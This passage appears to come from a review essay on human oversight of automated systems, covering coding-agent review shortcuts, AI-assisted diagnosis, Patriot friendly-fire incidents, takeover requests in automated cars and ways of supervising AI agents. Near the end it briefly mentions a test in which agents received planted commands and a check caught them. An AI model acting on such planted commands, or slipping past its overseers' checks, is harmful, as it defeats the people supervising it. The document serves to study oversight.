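These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on preparing the job and reviewing the result, and tended to notice trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. This counts somewhat against the idea that experienced users become active monitors. But the developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which left little to monitor, and the interviews took place before the period that Anthropic studied.

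Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took four shortcuts when reviewing an agent's finished work. They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and explanations, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and thinking they all "looked legit". Like the drivers on the test track who looked at an obstacle and hit it, this developer was paying attention but may not have been able to judge what was there.

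Taking over the work was also slow. A developer who wanted to make a small change, such as to a font size, spent a long time figuring out how the code worked because the agent had written it. When developers asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it and start over.

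Some of this inattention is reasonable. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would keep. Moray's argument about rare checks would support much the same approach. The shortcuts are more worrying when the stakes are high and the developer can't tell that the tests are poor.

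The interviews contain no measurements from before the developers began using agents, so they can't show that anyone's oversight got worse. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey with the same limit, in which 13 of 21 experienced users of coding agents worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. These users are in a good position to notice the decline that Mitchell and colleagues predict, but the survey recorded their worries and did not measure a decline.

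### Doctors who lose the AI or get wrong advice from it

Researchers have measured such a decline in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

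The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

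The same review gives reasons to doubt the finding. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the two groups may have differed, or detection may have varied with the season or been falling anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, also advises caution.

Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. The 747 pilots in Casner's experiment still flew fairly well by hand after years of heavy reliance on automation. The doctors may instead have changed how they looked at the screen, for example by waiting for the software to mark something. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would need retraining. Testing the same doctors again after a period without AI would help tell these explanations apart.

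Whether patients lose overall depends on how often doctors use the software. If it raises detection by six points when they use it and lowers detection by six points when they don't, a clinic gains only if it uses the software in more than half of its examinations. If the software adds only three points, the clinic gains only if it uses it in more than two thirds.

Learning with AI may have a different effect from switching to it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference. The result still bears on Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learn the manual skill, because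 software that points out what beginners have missed could also teach them to see it.

Other experiments leave the AI switched on but have it give wrong answers. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

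| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, but did not include unaided readings, so it can't show exactly how many errors the advice caused.

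Wrong advice may mislead people whether they think it comes from a machine or a person. In 2021 Gaube and colleagues gave 265 doctors chest X-rays with advice. Human experts had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it carried. Warning people that advice comes from a machine may therefore do little good.

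The X-rays and mammograms did not change while the doctors were thinking, so these errors are hard to attribute to a lack of time. An AI agent could receive the same kind of wrong approval even if it waits as long as the person needs to answer.

### Air defence

Wrong advice is more dangerous when operators have little time to decide. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks approaching objects and classifies them as aircraft or missiles. It can fire automatically or recommend that its crew fire.

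On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading straight for the crew. The Tornado did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

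The classification error therefore also created the deadline. A real missile would have left the crew about a minute to respond, but a friendly aircraft imposed no time limit. They could have discovered this only by doubting the software when doubt seemed most dangerous. According to the board, their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also lacked communications that could have shown them more of the air traffic.

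On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The software was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, and because the unit had set its system to fire automatically, they fired without a separate order. Unlike a coding agent with default settings, which waits for approval before acting, this system would fire unless someone prevented it.

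In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but the Iraqis fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Over that many sorties, even a very rare error becomes likely. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 20,000 sorties, it would make about two such mistakes.

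The board recommended giving operators more control. That might have prevented the second shooting, where nobody deliberately chose to fire. It would have helped less in the first, because the operators who fired on the Tornado made that decision themselves. They needed better information, or a way to find out whether it was safe to wait.

Armed forces are now buying AI agents for command. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices to see what could support such a promise.

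They conclude that established tests assume a more stable and predictable system than an agent. An agent that keeps a memory may behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. Operators who take over from such an agent may therefore not know from experience when it tends to fail, as professionals normally do with their equipment. When agents pass work to other agents, the operator may also have less time between a failure and its consequences.

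Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present does not guarantee oversight. They did not assess whether people can supervise these systems effectively, because that would require experiments with human operators, but they call it a research priority. Agent Network offers options and leaves the final choice to a commander, as Patriot left it to the crew that shot down the Tornado. If an agent misreads the situation, it may give the commander a wrong recommendation and the false impression that there is little time to question it.

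## Tests of ways to make handovers safer or to avoid them

Engineers who accept that people often take over late or badly disagree about what to change. Some want to give the person a clearer warning, more time and more practice. Others think the problem starts long before the warning, when the person stops taking part, and look for ways to keep them involved. The most sceptical want machines that stay safe even if nobody responds. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly with drivers, and have measured how fast people respond far more often than how well.

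### Better warnings, more time and practice

Supporters of improving the handover argue that people buy a Level 3 car so that they are allowed to read or work on the way, and that making them keep watching the road would take that away. They would leave the driver alone until a handover is needed, then try to help a distracted person take over quickly and smoothly.

The simplest change is to the signal that asks the driver to take over. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took control 1.41 seconds sooner when the request used vibration than when it was only visual. Sound gave the same gain, but each figure is based on five or fewer experiments. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), whose results Liang and colleagues list, found much smaller differences.

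| Signal | Average takeover time after a phone conversation | Average takeover time after watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Adding sound to a visual signal saved 0.45 seconds, or 15 metres of travel at 120 km/h, and a third signal saved no further time. Times varied more than that between drivers, with a standard deviation of about one second.

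These figures all measure speed, not quality. People also find combined signals more urgent and annoying, according to research cited in *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (2022). Annoyance matters little for a request that comes twice a year, but more for a notice that comes at every junction.

A signal can also tell the driver what to do or what is wrong. Earlier experiments described in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* found that naming the required action made drivers faster, and that information about the hazard improved their situation awareness, judging by their eye movements. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020), which combined 51 experiments, found that the information drivers received during a takeover had no effect on their performance.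 An average over many different displays could hide a few good ones. Better awareness may also change little when the only task is to steer around a stationary car. Displays that restore the driver's situation awareness are a plausible remedy, but there is not yet good evidence that they improve takeover quality.

### Asking the driver to watch first

Before a car's sensors detect anything wrong, its map can show that it is approaching a place where it might need help. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested a notice for such places in *Beyond mere take-over requests*. In a Munich simulator, drivers played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h. In one version, the car said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each zebra crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out from behind a bus stop or truck, it issued a takeover request five seconds before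 it would hit them. In the other version, drivers received only the takeover request.

| Average for 38 drivers | Takeover request only | Notice, then takeover request |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel, relative to the takeover request | 2.64 s after | 0.38 s before |
| First braking after the request | 2.30 s | 1.86 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.56 s | 2.83 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.7 m/s² | 8.4 m/s² |
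| Workload, out of 100 | 26.5 | 20.6 |

The notice helped drivers respond faster and left them a slightly larger safety margin, although the difference in braking force could be due to chance. Drivers preferred it by 31 to 7. They also understood that watching did not mean taking over, since they braked in only 1 of the 114 cases in which nobody crossed.

Part of the benefit may come from drivers hearing an alert 12 seconds ahead instead of five. Lu and colleagues did not test a plain takeover request at 12 seconds, which might have worked equally well but would have made drivers take over at every crossing, including the empty ones.

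In each driver's final drive, the car gave the notice and pedestrians stepped out, but no takeover request followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians despite having their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said they had been relying on the request. In the earlier sessions a request had accompanied every pedestrian, so drivers had in effect learned to wait for it. They would learn the same thing from a dependable car over a longer period. With only 38 drivers, the true share who would hit the pedestrians could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 percent.

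Pedestrians appeared at two crossings in five, far more often than a real car would need help. If drivers met one genuine problem in every 500 notices, many would probably stop looking up. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Tijerina and colleagues (2017) that found this "cry wolf" effect when notices often required no response. Wandtner's doctoral thesis at the University of Würzburg found that an explicit early alert also helped drivers decide when to put other tasks aside, and that they accepted it well. Early alerts suit events that are certain, such as the end of the motorway, because false alarms should be rare.

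### Time budgets that fit the driver

Giving operators more time has the best evidence for improving takeover quality, although Weaver and DeLucia call even that evidence weak. Research summarised in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found the fastest reactions with three seconds of warning, the safest and least demanding ones with seven, and the best situation awareness with 16 to 30 seconds. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* cites evidence that takeovers are safer with 10 to 60 seconds of warning.

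A single time budget is too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others, so Liang and colleagues want the car to predict how long each takeover will take and add a buffer. The prediction would use the traffic, the car's own state, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and where the driver is looking. They consider hand and foot sensors well validated. They describe measures of gaze as ready for use in one passage and as still "emerging" in another, because poor light or an object in front of the face can make the camera fail. The buffer has to cover the manoeuvre and any error in the prediction. Li and colleagues (2021) compared buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that met their limit on collisions.

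Suppose the car predicts 2.5 seconds for a driver who is watching the road and five seconds for one holding a tablet. With a buffer of six seconds, the budgets are 8.5 and 11 seconds. At 120 km/h the car needs to know about the problem 283 metres ahead for the first driver and 367 for the second, but a sensor range of 200 metres gives at most six seconds. The car could use the longer budgets only for problems it learns about from a map or from other vehicles. Otherwise it would have to drive more slowly while the driver is busy. To give the driver with the tablet 11 seconds within 200 metres, it could go no faster than

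200 / 11 = 18.2 m/s, or about 65 km/h.

A fixed buffer also protects slow drivers less. If the manoeuvre needs four of the six seconds, two remain for error in the predicted takeover time. With the log-normal spread used earlier, 12 percent of drivers with a median takeover time of 2.5 seconds would exceed that median by more than two seconds, compared with 25 percent of those with a median of five. The slower group would need an eight-second buffer to be equally protected. In real data, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that conditions with longer average takeover times had a much wider spread (r = 0.82).

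The prediction also has to cover more than the driver. In *When Context Dominates*, the type of hazard affected the manoeuvre more than the driver's other task did, so a camera pointed at the driver would not capture much of what determines the buffer. Adaptive budgets are still a proposal, which Liang and colleagues present as a framework for future experiments.

### Practice

Drivers respond about one second faster to their second takeover request than to their first, which suggests that a few practice requests before someone first uses a Level 3 car would be worthwhile. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* cites simulator experiments by Payre in which training improved how ordinary drivers recovered manual control. These trials tested people soon after training, and a driver whose first real request comes eight months later may have lost much of the benefit.

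In 2018 Landman and colleagues trained 20 pilots in an unfamiliar simulated aircraft that became hard to control. Half practised the faults in a predictable order, and half met them unannounced and in varied forms. The second group took longer to identify the faults during training, but understood and handled a surprise fault better afterwards. The groups did about equally well on tests without a surprise. The result needs repeating because each group had only ten pilots, but the varied training addresses the weakness Casner and colleagues had found in pilots who knew their drills but failed to recognise when to use them.

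### Keeping the person involved

Supporters of continuous involvement object that all of these remedies come too late, because the person has already lost track of the situation by the time a tone sounds, and in a silent failure no tone sounds at all. They would give up some of automation's convenience so that the person never has to catch up.

In shared steering, the driver and the machine both turn the wheel, and the driver feels the machine's steering as a gentle force. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive a simulator with several versions of this system. Some guided the wheel continuously, and others pushed only when the car was more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. All of them prevented large errors. Near the end of each drive, the guidance stopped without warning. Drivers then steered worse for a short time if the guidance had been continuous, but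 not if it had acted only when the car was far from the centre.

This experiment provides direct evidence on driving quality after a silent failure, which is rare in this field. Continuous help gave the best lane-keeping but also produced the after-effects, so shared steering can bring back a mild form of the problem it is meant to solve. The forces on the wheel showed that drivers and the guidance sometimes worked against each other. The experiment could not show whether people stay alert over months of shared steering. Because shared steering covers only steering, it would do little for a driver who fails to notice a stationary car ahead.

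Another option is to return the task to the operator at intervals. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this over three half-hour sessions, using the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 experiment on complacency. In the middle of the second session, some participants took back the automated engine task for ten minutes. They then caught significantly more of the automation's failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to encourage flying by hand for a related reason, to maintain skill. The laboratory result concerns attention over an hour or so, and does not show that ten minutes of manual driving on each trip would keep drivers alert for years. Each return to manual control is also a handover, with the unsteady steering that Merat and colleagues measured, so it should happen on an empty stretch of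 road.

### Driver monitoring in use

Most carmakers that sell partial automation rely instead on driver monitoring with escalating warnings. The clearest field evidence that warnings change behaviour comes from lorries driven by hand. Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) analysed commercial vehicles with cameras that detected signs of sleep. Compared with a period when the system recorded sleep events without giving warnings, these events fell by about two thirds when it alerted the driver, and by about 95 percent when it also notified the employer. Private motorists have no employer to notify, so the two-thirds reduction is the better guide for cars. The study counted sleep events detected by the monitoring system, not crashes.

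Mueller and colleagues followed Tesla drivers who used partial automation. The drivers learned to nudge the wheel in time to avoid a lockout, but they did not learn to watch the road more. Some owners used the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clips to the steering wheel and imitates a hand. In 2018 NHTSA ordered its maker to stop selling it.

Cameras are harder to fool than wheel sensors, but the software classified both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes as attentive. Even perfect gaze tracking would not have helped Lu and colleagues' three drivers, or those in Victor and colleagues' track experiment, who crashed with their eyes on the road. Monitoring can probably prevent the worst lapses, such as sleep or a long look at a phone, but it can't show whether a driver expects to have to act.

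### Machines that do not need a prompt takeover

Google's car project once relied on takeovers too. In autumn 2012 it let employees from outside the project use its cars for the motorway part of their commute. They had to promise to watch the road at all times, and they knew a camera was filming them. According to a report Google published in October 2015, one turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat so he could charge his phone. In 2017 John Krafcik, who by then ran the project, renamed Waymo, told reporters that others had put on make-up and that one had fallen asleep. He said it was hard for such people to take over because they had lost awareness of the context, and that the company dropped the idea of driver takeovers within days of seeing the nap.

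The company reasoned that better software would make the problem worse, because people quickly trust a system once they see it work. It therefore chose to build a car that handles every situation within its area of operation, including its own failures.

Google based this business decision on an observation, not a trial. It did not publish how many employees were inattentive, had no comparison group and did not try escalating warnings or a lockout first. A manufacturer of monitored Level 3 cars could argue that a modern camera-based monitoring system would have woken the employee who fell asleep. Still, the employees' behaviour is consistent with the later field studies of partial automation.

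Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo, the driverless service that followed, with human driving in the same cities, and estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and most of the authors work for Waymo. The study used ordinary driving as its benchmark, so it does not show that a driverless car is safer than a good car with a well-prepared driver. Waymo still relies on handovers, but to remote operators, which removed the deadline for each car but led to queues during the San Francisco blackout.

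A machine can also leave the person in charge and act alone only when they have run out of time. Cicchino (2017), at IIHS, compared crash rates of cars with and without such equipment. Cars that only warned of a collision ahead had 27 percent fewer rear-end crashes, and cars that also braked by themselves had 50 percent fewer. Automatic braking thus prevented almost a third of the crashes that remained with a warning alone:

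1 − 0.50 / 0.73 = 32%.

These drivers were driving by hand, and buyers who choose safety equipment may be more careful than others. Still, the result comes from real crashes, which is true of the evidence for hardly any other remedy. But emergency braking did nothing in the two BlueCruise crashes at motorway speed.

Since 2014, American F-16 fighter aircraft have carried a similar system, which predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It waits until a conscious pilot would already have acted, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it. The US Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had passed out and could not have responded to any warning. Automatic protection in nuclear plants follows the same principle, but over minutes instead of seconds.

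### When stopping is dangerous

An F-16 can safely pull up because the air above it is almost always empty. A reactor that shuts down can stay shut down, as long as cooling continues. Railway signalling keeps other trains out of a section where one has stopped. Motorways have no such protection, so a car that stops in its lane relies on every driver behind it to notice.

Stopping in a live lane can lead to a collision, as it did for two Teslas in October 2025. Popa, drawing on reporting by Electrek, describes a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 p.m. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into another lorry. The second Model 3 was stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. when a pickup truck hit it across the full width of its rear. Tesla withheld the explanation for each stop, the software version and whether the cars were on roads the system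 was designed for.

The cars may have stopped because the system got no response from the driver, braked for a nonexistent obstacle or developed a fault, or because the driver stopped them. A crash would be a failure of a fallback manoeuvre only in the first case. The crashes still show that cars stationary in a motorway lane at night are in great danger, whatever made them stop.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the danger depends on traffic and on the time spent in the lane. Suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour use the lane and the car stands there for five minutes. About 125 vehicles have to avoid it. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to, the chance of a collision is

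1 − 0.9999¹²⁵ ≈ 1.2%.

A fallback manoeuvre that stops the car reduces risk only if the car uses it rarely and for good reason. Stopping is far better than driving on with failing software and a sleeping driver, but far worse than having an attentive driver take over. If a false alarm triggers the stop, it does only harm.

*Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* recommends that the car stop at a safe spot when the driver doesn't respond. Reaching the hard shoulder removes most of the exposure to traffic, but the car may first have to cross two lanes with the fault that triggered the handover. Slowing gradually with hazard lights on gives drivers behind more time to react but keeps the car in the lane longer. Engineers can't choose between these stops without knowing how often each kind leads to a crash, and no one outside the company has that information because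 the reports are redacted.

### Control before and after an agent's run

Unlike a car in traffic, an AI agent that sorts email can usually stop without getting in anyone's way, but it may take dozens of small actions an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a person can't oversee such an agent well while it runs, because approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and looking only at overall patterns would reveal some harms too late.

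One proposal is to move most human control to the time before and after the agent's run. In the example given, a research leader has an agent that answers routine mail, schedules meetings and declines minor requests. Before it starts, she writes down what it may do, what it must never do, which values should guide it and when it must consult her. Afterwards she inspects its logs and its reasons, and revises the instructions for the next run. She still takes over during a run, but only under conditions she chose in advance.

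Baum and colleagues base the structure on Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, so they shift effort to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. They also draw on how managers delegate. A human assistant learns an organisation's unwritten rules from colleagues and can say whether an instruction makes sense. An agent may not do either reliably, so the research leader has to explain much more explicitly.

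The scheme can fail in four places. The user may forget to say that unpublished results are confidential, the agent may interpret the rule too narrowly or break it, or she may miss the breach in the logs. The conditions under which the agent checks with her also help only with problems that somebody foresaw. An agent that does not recognise a message as confidential will fail silently, without asking her about it.

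Inspection afterwards is also a slow way to find rare errors. If the agent sends 200 messages a day, one of them harmful, and she reads ten at random, she has a 5 percent chance of finding the harmful one. On average, she would find the first after 20 days, when 20 people had received such a message. Baum and colleagues present inspection mainly as a way to improve the next run. To prevent harm that can't be undone, she has to limit beforehand what the agent can send, or to whom.

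Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account but do not test it. Anthropic's test with planted commands comes closest to testing part of it. An automatic check stopped far more of the commands than the human testers did, which supports setting some limits before the run over asking a person at each step. But Anthropic designed the check for known kinds of danger, and the result does not show that ordinary users could write such limits for their own work.

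Mitchell and colleagues would rather help the human overseer during the run. They want developers to add deliberate points of friction and displays that help people regain awareness, and employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill at the underlying work. An experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gives some support for friction. In it, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Designs that made people think before they saw or accepted the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to leave them out.

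Planted errors might also keep overseers alert. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons. They missed many when weapons were rare, but did better after short bursts in which weapons were common and they received feedback. An employer could similarly insert harmless fake mistakes into agents' work for reviewers to catch. The gain may not carry over, because recognising a gun takes seconds, while judging a late step in an agent's work may take minutes.

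### What works for which handover

Automatic emergency braking, which acts when the driver does not, is the only remedy here with a benefit shown in crash records. The evidence for the others comes from simulators, laboratories or indirect measures such as glances, and much of it covers only one kind of handover.

| Remedy | Handover it could help with | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or vibration in the request | Requested | Well supported for speed, little shown for quality |
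| Longer time budget | Requested, if the car knows of the problem early | Fairly well supported for quality |
| Early notice to watch | Requested, at known places | One good simulator comparison; some drivers still waited for the request |
| Budget set from a predicted takeover time | Requested | Plausible, not yet shown to work in use |
| Displays that rebuild the picture | Requested | Plausible, with conflicting results |
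| Varied, unannounced practice | Forced, with unfamiliar faults | Promising in one small trial with pilots |
| Shared steering | Silent steering failures | Supported in a simulator, with short after-effects |
| Periodic manual operation | Silent | Supported in the laboratory for about an hour |
| Driver monitoring with escalation | Silent and requested | Changes visible behaviour; no proof of understanding |
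| Automatic emergency action | Any in which the person acts too late | Supported by real crash records, within the system's limits |
| Fallback manoeuvre | Unanswered requests | Necessary in principle; risk in live traffic poorly known |
| Limits set before an agent's run | Silent and requested, for foreseen dangers | One company test of an automatic check |
| Friction and planted errors for overseers | Requests for approval and silent errors | Plausible, from experiments on other tasks |
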